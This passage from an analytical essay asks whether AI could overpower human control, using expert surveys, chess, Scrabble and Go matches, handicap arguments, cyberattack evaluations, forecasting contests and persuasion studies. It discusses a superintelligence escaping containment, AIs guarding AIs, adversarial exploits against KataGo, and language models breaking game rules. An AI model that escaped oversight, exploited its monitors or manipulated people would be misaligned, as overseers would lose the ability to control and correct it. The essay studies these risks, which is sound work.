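Newer surveys have far more respondents, but the people who answer may still be unrepresentative. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question is much closer to loss of control than Kruel's was. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers.

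About 20,000 researchers were invited to take the survey, and roughly one in seven did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If other sceptics also declined, the published figures are too high. Grace and colleagues looked for such differences between those who answered and those who didn't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

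Answers can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a version of the same question before a talk on the subject, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably comes from the kind of person who attends such an event.

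*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey with detailed results, had very different findings. It analysed answers from 4,260 researchers who were asked to name, in their own words, their biggest worry about AI. Only 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. One respondent was worried about people deploying AI much stupider than a superintelligence for their own benefit, and not about a superintelligent machine going rogue. Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

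O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to the attention that long-term risks receive. That holds for researchers' priorities, but asking people for their greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think other outcomes are. A researcher could put the chance of losing control at 10% and still name misinformation, which is already happening. The two surveys are therefore compatible, because many researchers can give catastrophe a 5% chance while few put it first. Among those who thought general AI inevitable (about half), 5% named existential risk or alignment, against 1% of those who didn't. The O'Donovan survey went to 99,516 people, of whom fewer than one in twelve started it, and it closed in July 2024, before AI agents became common.

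AI researchers have more recently expressed greater concern. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They may want this for other reasons, such as jobs or misuse, so the survey result doesn't measure how many expect to lose control. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, was signed by 1,171 people who work at leading AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI's abilities will accelerate beyond people's power to understand or control the systems, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the pace. The statement doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree, but the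 signatories know current systems at first hand, which was impossible for the AAAI's panellists in 2009.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes an international scientific report on the range of expert opinion: some consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and some think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe.

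### What the two sides disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast to find out whether people who differ this much simply care about different things. They used language models to break each guest's view into a conclusion and its premises, and to classify the premises as facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions or values. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for conflicts within each pair. They counted a conflict as a root if it would remain even after the others were settled.

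Claims about causes made up 40% of the roots, forecasts 26%, facts about the present 19%, and values only 11%. The share for present facts was about half what one would expect from how often the guests mentioned them. Optimists argued, for example, that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it and evolution doesn't, while pessimists argued that technology would outpace human oversight. Almost nobody argued that losing humanity would be acceptable.

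The guests of one podcast are not a sample of experts, and the host invited some of them because they hold strong views. Language models did the sorting, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found no invented content. A shared wish not to die out shows only limited agreement on values, since people who share it can still disagree about how much control they would give up for cures or wealth.

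One pair that Koçak and colleagues examine is the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects machines to improve gradually and good AIs to defend against bad ones, much as spam filters defend against spam. Yampolskiy thinks there is no second chance with a risk of this kind. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

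## What chess and Scrabble programs show about facing a stronger player

Nobody has seen the contest that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about, but in several board games people have already faced machines that play better than they do. Because games have fixed rules, a clear winner and a record of every move, researchers can separate the effects of skill, luck and starting position. It is unclear whether the results carry over to a world without fixed rules.

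### Three matches

Deep Blue first played Garry Kasparov in 1996. It won the opening game but lost the match, drawing two games and losing three. IBM's engineers then doubled the size of the machine and added chess knowledge, and in 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5, with two wins, three draws and a loss, as AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* recounts.

Six games are too few to establish who is better. Two equal players who draw half their games in the long run each have about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match outright. IBM retired the machine within months, so nobody could repeat the test.

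Maven, a Scrabble program by Brian Sheppard, also lost its first match against the person it later beat. Adam Logan, a mathematician and one of the best players in North America, won both games of a match in 1997. They played a 14-game match in July 1998. Logan won three of the first four games, and Maven won six of the next seven. In the twelfth game Logan led by 98 points with only a few moves left, but Maven played MOUTHPART and won 440–438. Maven won the match 9–5.

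Even that margin could be luck, since each of two equal players has about a 21% chance of winning nine or more games out of 14. The quality of the moves is better evidence that Maven was the stronger player. According to analysis after the match, Logan lost an average of 40 points a game through mistakes, and Maven lost nine.

The third match took place in Toronto in November 2006. David Boys, the 1995 world Scrabble champion, qualified by finishing ahead of about 100 other competitors. He played Quackle, a free program whose main designers included students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Boys won the first two games of a best-of-five, but Quackle won the next three, the last by 482–465, according to Time magazine.

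### How Deep Blue and Maven chose their moves

Deep Blue looked at its legal moves, the possible replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on for many turns, going deeper where the play was most forcing. It scored the position at the end of each line, then worked backwards on the assumption that each side would pick what was best for itself. Alpha-beta search let it skip most of the possible lines. Once it found one reply that showed a move to be worse than an alternative already found, it could ignore all the other replies to that move. The machine had 480 special chips and examined about 200 million positions a second, compared with perhaps two for Kasparov. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), also credit a complex scoring function and a database of grandmasters' games.

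Maven could not search this way, because a Scrabble player doesn't see the opponent's tiles or know which ones will come out of the bag. It also had more than 700 legal moves to consider in an average position, compared with about 40 in chess. Several routines therefore picked out promising moves, such as those that score well and leave useful letters behind, or make it harder for the opponent to play all seven tiles for a bonus. Maven then dealt the opponent an imaginary set of tiles, played out the next few turns, and repeated this with other tiles, typically about a thousand times. It chose the move with the best average result. Pena (1999), in *Scrabble*, explains that Maven made good hands more likely in the imaginary deals, because strong players keep letters that combine well. Near the end of the game, when few tiles remained hidden, it switched to more exact searches.

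Neither method involves anything like a person's understanding of the game. Deep Blue had no plan beyond the positions it examined, and Maven did not know what its words meant. (Nor do many human champions, who memorise the word list without the definitions.)

### How strong the programs are now

Logan won the human world championship in 2025, 27 years after losing to Maven. *Adam Logan crowned Scrabble champ*, in The Justice, describes how he beat Nigel Richards, who has won a record eight world titles in three languages, by four games to two in Accra. So the player Maven beat in 1998 was strong and not in decline. No program took part in the 2025 championship, so Logan's title does not show that people have caught up with programs.

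Scrabble programs have improved too, but they will never win every game. *Beyond Leave Tables* (2025), a post on Cesar's Blog by a developer of the programs on the Scrabble site Woogles, describes a simple program called HastyBot. It lists every legal move and picks the best combination of points scored and letters kept. It doesn't look ahead, and it blunders in endgames, but the developer would bet on only a few dozen people in the world to beat it over 100 games. The site's strongest program, BestBot, simulates later turns as Maven did and solves endgames exactly. It takes minutes per move instead of microseconds, and beats HastyBot 59% to 60% of the time.

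Chess leaves much less to luck than Scrabble, and people can no longer compete with the best programs on equal terms. The free program Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, according to the January 2026 release notes for Stockfish 18. On the most powerful machines it examines over 500 million positions a second. That is only two and a half times Deep Blue's speed, and most of the improvement has come from choosing better which positions to examine.

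By the Stockfish developers' figures, a chess program that examined every move, with 30 legal moves at each turn, would need about two weeks to look ten turns ahead (five by each side). It would have to examine 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, positions at 500 million a second. The developers explain that Stockfish discards most moves early and, in very deep searches, follows on average only about 1.5 per turn. Looking fifty turns ahead then means examining 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million, positions, which takes little more than a second. Stockfish sometimes misses a short forced win because it has discarded the right move, but no human player is good enough to exploit this regularly.

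### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Deep Blue's builders knew that it would try to win, but they could not have predicted its next move. Yudkowsky discussed this in an October 2008 blog post, *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so his best guess for either man is the move that looks best to Yudkowsky himself. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't help him predict any single move, but it does help him predict that the game will probably end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

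His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the car will turn at each junction, but he is confident enough that it will reach the airport to get in. He can be this confident without knowing the city himself, but he does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

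When a discussion site reran the post as *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a reader objected that coins behave the same way. Nobody can predict one fair toss, but anyone can predict that about half of a thousand will be heads, and coins aren't intelligent. The objection shows that unpredictable steps with a predictable result are not enough to identify intelligence. But the two cases differ when something gets in the way. If roadworks close a street, the driver takes another and still reaches the airport, but if someone bends the coins to favour tails, nothing brings the proportion of heads back to a half.

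Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why studying harder can't remove the uncertainty about a stronger player's moves. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making that move. So as people become surer that a program is stronger than they are, they become less sure how it will win, even as they grow more confident that it will. Similarly, an agent that builds a more capable successor must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

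This was a problem for any plan to list the ways a superintelligence might escape and block each one. Blocking a route stops the machine only if no other route is open. People can block only the routes they have thought of, and a more capable machine may find others. If they could be certain of finding its best route themselves, they would already be as good at escaping as the machine.

The argument is weaker against plans that reduce what a machine can do. A chess player in check with only one legal reply is predictable, however strong. Taking away a driver's car keys works without predicting where the driver would have gone. Such restrictions depend on knowing every available move. The rules of chess specify them all, but engineers have to work out what a real computer system can do, and they may overlook something. Prediction also becomes easier with a machine's help. An amateur who runs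 a copy of Stockfish can often predict what another copy will play, but then has to trust the first copy.

### Whether an odd move is a mistake

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation. Professional commentators thought several of its moves in the first two games were errors and judged the positions even or in Lee's favour, but AlphaGo won both games. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) argued that the commentators had probably misjudged the positions. AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it did not need to build the visible lead that people expect from a strong player.

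Yudkowsky drew a general rule from this. If a person thinks X is the best move and a far stronger program plays Y, the person should conclude that X is worse or Y is better than it looked. He compared people who think they can see AlphaGo's mistakes to people who think they can spot an exploitable pattern in share prices just by looking. They may have plausible reasons, but there is a strong presumption that they are wrong.

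Even someone who sees the move may not understand it. Yudkowsky imagines a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house and finds the plans for an air conditioner. This person might understand cooling by evaporating water, because it resembles sweating. They would not understand the air conditioner, because nobody yet knew how a gas changes temperature with pressure. An overseer who demands to see an AI's plans in advance could likewise fail to understand them.

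Lee then won the fourth game, after AlphaGo played some moves that really were bad. Yudkowsky had written his comments after the second game and posted them during the third, and he added a note that AlphaGo's loss at least partly invalidated them. He suggested that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to follow, but a few were actually stupid. He used the term "Kasparov Window" for the range in which a machine is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a person to understand, exploit and sometimes beat it, and admitted that this range might be wider than he had thought. He thought chess programs had left it years earlier, so he kept the rule unchanged for them. AlphaGo won the last game and the match, 4–1.

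A program in this range is especially hard to supervise. Suppose that 19 of every 20 odd-looking moves are good and one is a blunder. A supervisor who vetoes all of them will be wrong 19 times out of 20. The veto is still worth having if one blunder does more harm than 19 good moves do good, as it might if the blunder could not be undone. Yudkowsky's rule gives the likelihood that the machine is mistaken, but it doesn't settle how much risk to accept. It also assumes that the machine and the supervisor have the same goal. Kasparov could be sure that Deep Blue's best moves were good for Deep Blue, but they were bad for him because he was its opponent.

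### What a rating predicts

Chess players measure differences in strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

When *D* is 0, *E* is 0.5. It rises to 0.76 with a lead of 200 rating points, 0.91 with 400 and 0.99 with 800. Each additional 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten, so the stronger player should score ten times as much as the weaker one with a lead of 400, and a hundred times as much with a lead of 800.

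These are shares of the points, not chances of winning. A player who scores 76 out of 100 might have won 76 games and lost 24, or won 52 and drawn 48. Draws can therefore make a clearly stronger player look only slightly better. In the Stockfish team's example, a player who wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 takes 58.5% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of only about 60 rating points. Stockfish 19, the newest version, gains up to 44 rating points on its predecessor, enough for an expected score of about 56%, but it wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses.

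Rating differences are meaningful only within one group of players, because adding 1,000 to everybody's rating in that group would leave every prediction the same. The formula therefore can't predict how a champion would do against a program from the difference between their ratings. Comparing two groups requires enough games between them, and the best programs and the best people hardly ever play each other on level terms.

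Even lists made up entirely of programs can give the same program different ratings. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. Both lists are for chess variants with altered starting positions, and they have different sets of opponents. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the same version between 3553 and 3665, depending on the time allowed. The highest and lowest of these ratings are 540 points apart. On a single scale, that gap would predict a 96% score for the higher-rated player, so ratings from different lists can't be compared directly.

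Forecasts of how a person would score against a chess program depend heavily on which rating list is used. The highest official rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A player with that rating would score about 21 points in 1,000 games against Stockfish 18 by the lowest of the program's four listed ratings, and only about one point by the highest. The Stockfish team says the gap has become almost impossible to measure, because a human would have to play until they had at least a handful of wins and draws. Once a machine is far enough ahead, people learn very little from another loss about how far ahead it is.

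### Luck in one game and in many

In Scrabble the better player often loses. According to Cesar's Blog, the best human player at a given time, such as Richards, loses about a quarter of all games and closer to half of those against other top players. In games between two of the site's programs, whoever moves first wins about 56% of the time. The program Quackle won 18 games and lost 7 in rated tournaments, according to Cross-Tables' *Quackle*, even though it outscored its opponents by an average of 100 points a game and some of them were of modest strength.

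Suppose a program wins 60% of its games against some opponent, and each game is independent of the others. It can win a best-of-five match by three games to none, three to one or three to two. The probabilities of these are about 0.22, 0.26 and 0.21, which add up to 0.68. Over a best-of-101 match the program wins about 98% of the time. The same calculation for other levels of superiority gives:

| Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning a best-of-five | Chance of winning a best-of-101 |
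|---|---|---|
| 52% | 54% | 66% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

An opponent with a 40% chance of winning each game therefore has a 32% chance of winning a short match and a 2% chance of winning a long one. Luck protects the weaker side in a single game but hardly at all over many, because good and bad luck largely cancel out while the difference in skill persists. The protection disappears sooner if the weaker side must win every game. A player with a 40% chance in each game wins five in a row about once in a hundred attempts. The risk of losing can also hold back the stronger side, as it did Omohundro's chess robot, but only until the odds improve.

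People can also be slow to notice that they are outclassed when a game involves a lot of luck. In a second Toronto showdown, in 2011, Quackle won the first two games against Logan by 535–362 and 453–390, and Logan won the next two by 500–323 and 437–406 (Chew 2011). Quackle finished 28 points ahead in total, but four games were too few to show which was the better player. When the developer at Woogles tested a new program against HastyBot, it took 255,626 games to establish that the new program won 51.7% of them. Over 100 games, luck alone commonly shifts the result by five percentage points in either direction, which would have hidden such a small difference.

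### Playing with fewer pieces

All these calculations assume that both sides start on equal terms. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks people who worry about superintelligence forget how much depends on this. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he imagines a chess opponent a hundred times smarter than any human. If it has a full set of pieces, the world's best players could at most hope for a draw. If it has only its king and pawns, Hoel, who is not a practised player, expects to beat it easily by trading piece for piece until it has nothing left.

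Hoel would start this game with 39 points against eight, by the usual count of one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. Trading pieces helps whoever is ahead. For example, a player who is only a knight up has 39 points against 36, a lead of about 8%. After the players exchange queens, rooks, bishops and a pair of knights, the score is 11 to 8, a lead of almost 40%. Even the most intelligent machine cannot find a saving move in a position that has none, unless it can change the position by some means outside the rules, as some language models have done.

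Hoel extends the argument to StarCraft, a computer strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies at the same time. He guesses that great human players would consistently beat a superintelligence that had to start 30 seconds late, because thinking a hundred times faster would not make its factories work a hundred times faster. He concludes that numbers, position and resources tend to matter more in complicated games, and intelligence less.

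He is right that a large enough handicap beats any amount of skill. It is harder to know how large the handicap has to be, because that depends on how well the weaker player can use it. In 2016 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top players, played four games against the program Komodo with small advantages such as an extra pawn or several free moves at the start. He drew three and lost the fourth. But in 2020 another grandmaster, David Smerdon, beat Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without a knight.

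Smerdon won with an extra knight, but that advantage is not always enough. Most chess programs choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly. When such a program starts a knight down, every move seems to lose, so it has no good way to choose between them. Developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, have trained versions to play with missing pieces. These avoid trades that would simplify the game and steer towards positions in which a human is likely to go wrong. Without a knight, Leela has beaten grandmasters in blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, and without a queen it has beaten many club players. People do better against it when they have longer to think.

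The handicap a person needs to be safe depends on how well the machine exploits human error as well as on how well it plays chess, so a test against one program can give false confidence about another. People who relied on a material advantage would need a wide margin and would want to simplify the game quickly, as Hoel does by trading pieces.

Hoel argues more broadly that an AI trying to conquer the world would be like a StarCraft player starting with a single worker while the enemy's bases cover the whole map. He asks how a machine could manage it if it can't even predict next week's weather. The airport example suggests an answer, since the driver only needs to respond to traffic, not predict it. One of Hoel's readers similarly argues that a plan can succeed whatever the weather. Another reader questions the starting position and thinks it more likely that people will leave decisions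 to machines until they can't manage without them. In chess terms, people would be giving back the machine's missing pieces during the game, so the handicap argument works only while people keep their advantage.

### A hidden weakness in Go programs

Yudkowsky expected Go programs without AlphaGo's bugs to exist within a few years. By 2022 the free program KataGo was far stronger than any human, but it still had a serious bug. In "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

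Human amateurs could easily beat the adversary, but it had found a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs that the adversary had never trained against.

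These results do not fit on the Elo scale. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Ratings that fit the first two results would place KataGo above the adversary, so the Elo formula would predict that the adversary takes less than half the points against KataGo, but it takes nearly all of them. An Elo rating describes how a program does against the kind of opponent it usually meets, and an opponent who looks for an unusual way to play may get a completely different result.

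KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. In "Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each:

- Against KataGo trained on positions that its developers had prepared from the known attack, a new adversary won 91% of the time.
- The researchers then put KataGo through repeated rounds in which it trained against an adversary and a fresh adversary trained against the improved version. At the end, a new adversary still won 81% of the time.
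- They also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the fault lay in the old type. An adversary won 78% of the time.

The defences often worked against the attacks they were designed for, but they did not remove the underlying weakness. Most of the new attacks used variations of the same ring.

For people hoping to control a more capable machine, this is the most encouraging evidence from games, because the weaker side won without a head start or luck. It is also a reason for caution about using one AI to guard another, since the guard may have a similar weakness. The researchers could have their adversary play game after game against an unchanging copy of KataGo, and losing did them no harm. People facing a hostile superintelligence might lack those advantages.

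## Whether superior skill would be enough outside games

A chess program only chooses moves on the board. People who lose to it still control the computer it runs on and can switch it off, as IBM could have done with Deep Blue. Even if people kept losing to such programs indefinitely, it would not reduce their control over anything outside the game.

Chess also differs from the world in having a complete list of legal moves, equal forces at the start and an agreed aim. The lack of such a list in the world favours a clever machine, but people start with nearly all the money, land, factories and chips. And one chess player can win only if the other loses, whereas a person and a machine might have compatible goals.

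A game also allows endless practice. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, point out that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, could go back to an earlier position and try another move. Life doesn't allow this. Long plans also give a learner very little feedback. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a learner gets through ten steps about 35% of the time, but a hundred steps only about once in 38,000 attempts. Developers have since found partial solutions, such as starting with training on human writing and using many shorter tasks, and AI agents now work for many hours at a time.

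### Narrow experts and general ones

The AI researcher Alan Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, blamed the worry on a false picture of intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, with each animal species at its own level and machines gradually moving up. He thought intelligence had many dimensions, and that AI systems were extremely good in small areas and useless elsewhere. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't drive, and the driverless car that won a US government competition in 2007 couldn't play chess. A program could pass each problem to the right specialist system (a "big switch"), but it would not combine abilities the way a person does.

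Bundy expected a "zoo" of specialised machines, with people coordinating them and stepping in when one faced a problem it couldn't handle. He was more afraid of stupid machines that people mistake for clever ones. Missile-warning systems had raised false alarms over a rising moon and a flock of geese, and only human checks prevented a response.

General models have since done things that Bundy expected only from specialized systems, if at all. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A computer-checked version followed a day later. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, came in November. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that he had doubted language models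 could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but dropped the objection once they were solving important open problems in mathematics.

General models can also break into computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

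AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many of the practices that defenders recommend, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, typically in 15.4 hours and at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a typical cost of $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

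Several conditions made this easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking. Nobody defended the network during the attacks, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Twelve successes in a row are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would produce such a run about 5% of the time. Results on real software and hardware were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The model solved none of the challenges that Irregular classes as "Elite".

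So Bundy was wrong about the zoo, but he was right that intelligence is not a single scale. This matters less than he thought, because a machine can win a contest by being ahead only on the dimensions that decide it. But one missing ability can ruin a plan. GoteNoSente, a strong amateur chess player who comments under that name on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests as a rule of thumb that a program far below human level is as good as its best abilities make it, while a program at or above human level is only as good as its worst. Chess programs were superhuman at spotting short tactics for years before they could beat champions, who exploited the programs' weaknesses in other areas.

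If that rule also holds outside games, a machine's great skill at mathematical proofs and hacking is a poor guide to when it could overpower people. The timing would depend on whichever necessary ability it gained last, perhaps running a supply chain or keeping a large operation secret.

### Bodies and culture

Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher, was one of the complete sceptics among the commentators on Chalmers's paper. In his reply, "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out", he argued that intelligence depends on a body that senses and acts, and on a surrounding society and culture, so a mind cut off from these could do little, however fast it ran.

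Chalmers answered that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, engineers could give an AI both. They could put the system in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or they could simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings, which would take more computing power. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that Heylighen's only reason was that values need a rich environment, so the concern would not apply to an AI that has one.

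"Simply" understates the difficulty, but culture has turned out to be easier to supply than a body. Language models learn an enormous amount of it from human writing, without living in a society. An AI can design a factory in minutes, but people still pour the concrete and maintain the machines. Heylighen's objection is weak as a claim about how intelligent a machine could become, but much stronger as a claim about its dependence on people. A machine that needs human labor is as vulnerable to strikes and desertion as a tyrant is, provided that the workers know what they are working on.

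### Long plans in an unpredictable world

In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expected AI to overtake people at hacking, software engineering and parts of science, but they doubted that it would gain a comparable advantage in strategy.

They separate short-term goals from long-term ones. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing a program to a specification are short-term goals, because people can judge the finished product on its merits. Guiding a company through the next decade is a long-term goal, and nobody can be confident about the strategy until someone has carried it out. A system with short-term goals may still act on the world, for example by driving a car, so the category includes more than Karnofsky's tools.

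On their account, humans would lose control only if very capable AIs with long-term goals also outclassed people who have AIs with short-term goals to help them. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, if any.

Their main reason is that many systems become unpredictable after a certain time, however good the forecaster. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately then offsets about ten doublings, which extends the useful forecast by only 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days, so a planner with vastly better information can forecast only a little further ahead.

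Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army tests of cognitive ability. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the whole range of human scores may be small compared with the gap between a person and such a machine. In the same data, heads of large companies outscored heads of small ones, who were 0.4 standard deviations above average.

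Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also questions whether intelligence is an overwhelming advantage. The advantage depends largely on how much room for improvement a task leaves. Noughts and crosses leaves none, because a careful child can already force a draw against any opponent. Nobody knows how much room diplomacy or running a company leaves.

#### What forecasting contests show

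Forecasting tournaments test part of this argument. In summer 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points a question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

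Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared constantly improving AI with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the complaint is fair. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on tests that use questions whose answers were already known, because the answers can leak into what the AI reads. The Metaculus contest is the best of these comparisons because it has neither problem.

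People and bots may score equally because both are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, as Barak and Edelman would expect, or because the bots are just passing the human level as they improve. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, gives some support for a limit. Of the 527 forecasters, human and artificial, that ForecastBench had tested by August, none reliably beat the market price that came with the question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports evidence against a limit. One company founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes such stories, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to tell theirs.

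Accuracy on a single question also doesn't measure what de Neufville considers AI's main advantage, which is how much research it can do. He writes that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. So an AI that is no more accurate than the best people can still examine far more options before it chooses one.

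A planner that reacts quickly has less need to see far ahead. In the weather example, a planner that measures again every day corrects each error before it grows by more than about 40%. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to intricate schemes laid down years in advance than to a machine that adjusts its course faster than its opponents do. They could reply that people with AI advisers can adjust quickly too, though only as fast as the people can read the advice and decide. Most of the tournament questions concern the next few weeks or months, so the results are weak evidence about strategy over decades.

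### Influence over people

Barak and Edelman were sceptical about social manipulation, one of the abilities on Bostrom's list. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence can help.

Experiments since then have found moderate but real effects. In one of the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The version most optimised for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 among people who initially disagreed. More than a third of the effect remained a month later. Packing the conversation with factual claims helped most, while tailoring the message to the individual helped very little. The more persuasive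 versions also tended to be less accurate.

Opinions about candidates are harder to move. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots talk to American voters before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters towards him by about one and a half points. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of around ten points.

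*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether machines are better at this than people, which the numbers above don't show on their own. People taking a quiz chatted with a persuader who argued for a particular answer, sometimes the wrong one. They followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 7.6 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, who could earn a bonus for success. That model dates from 2024, so the gap may well be larger now.

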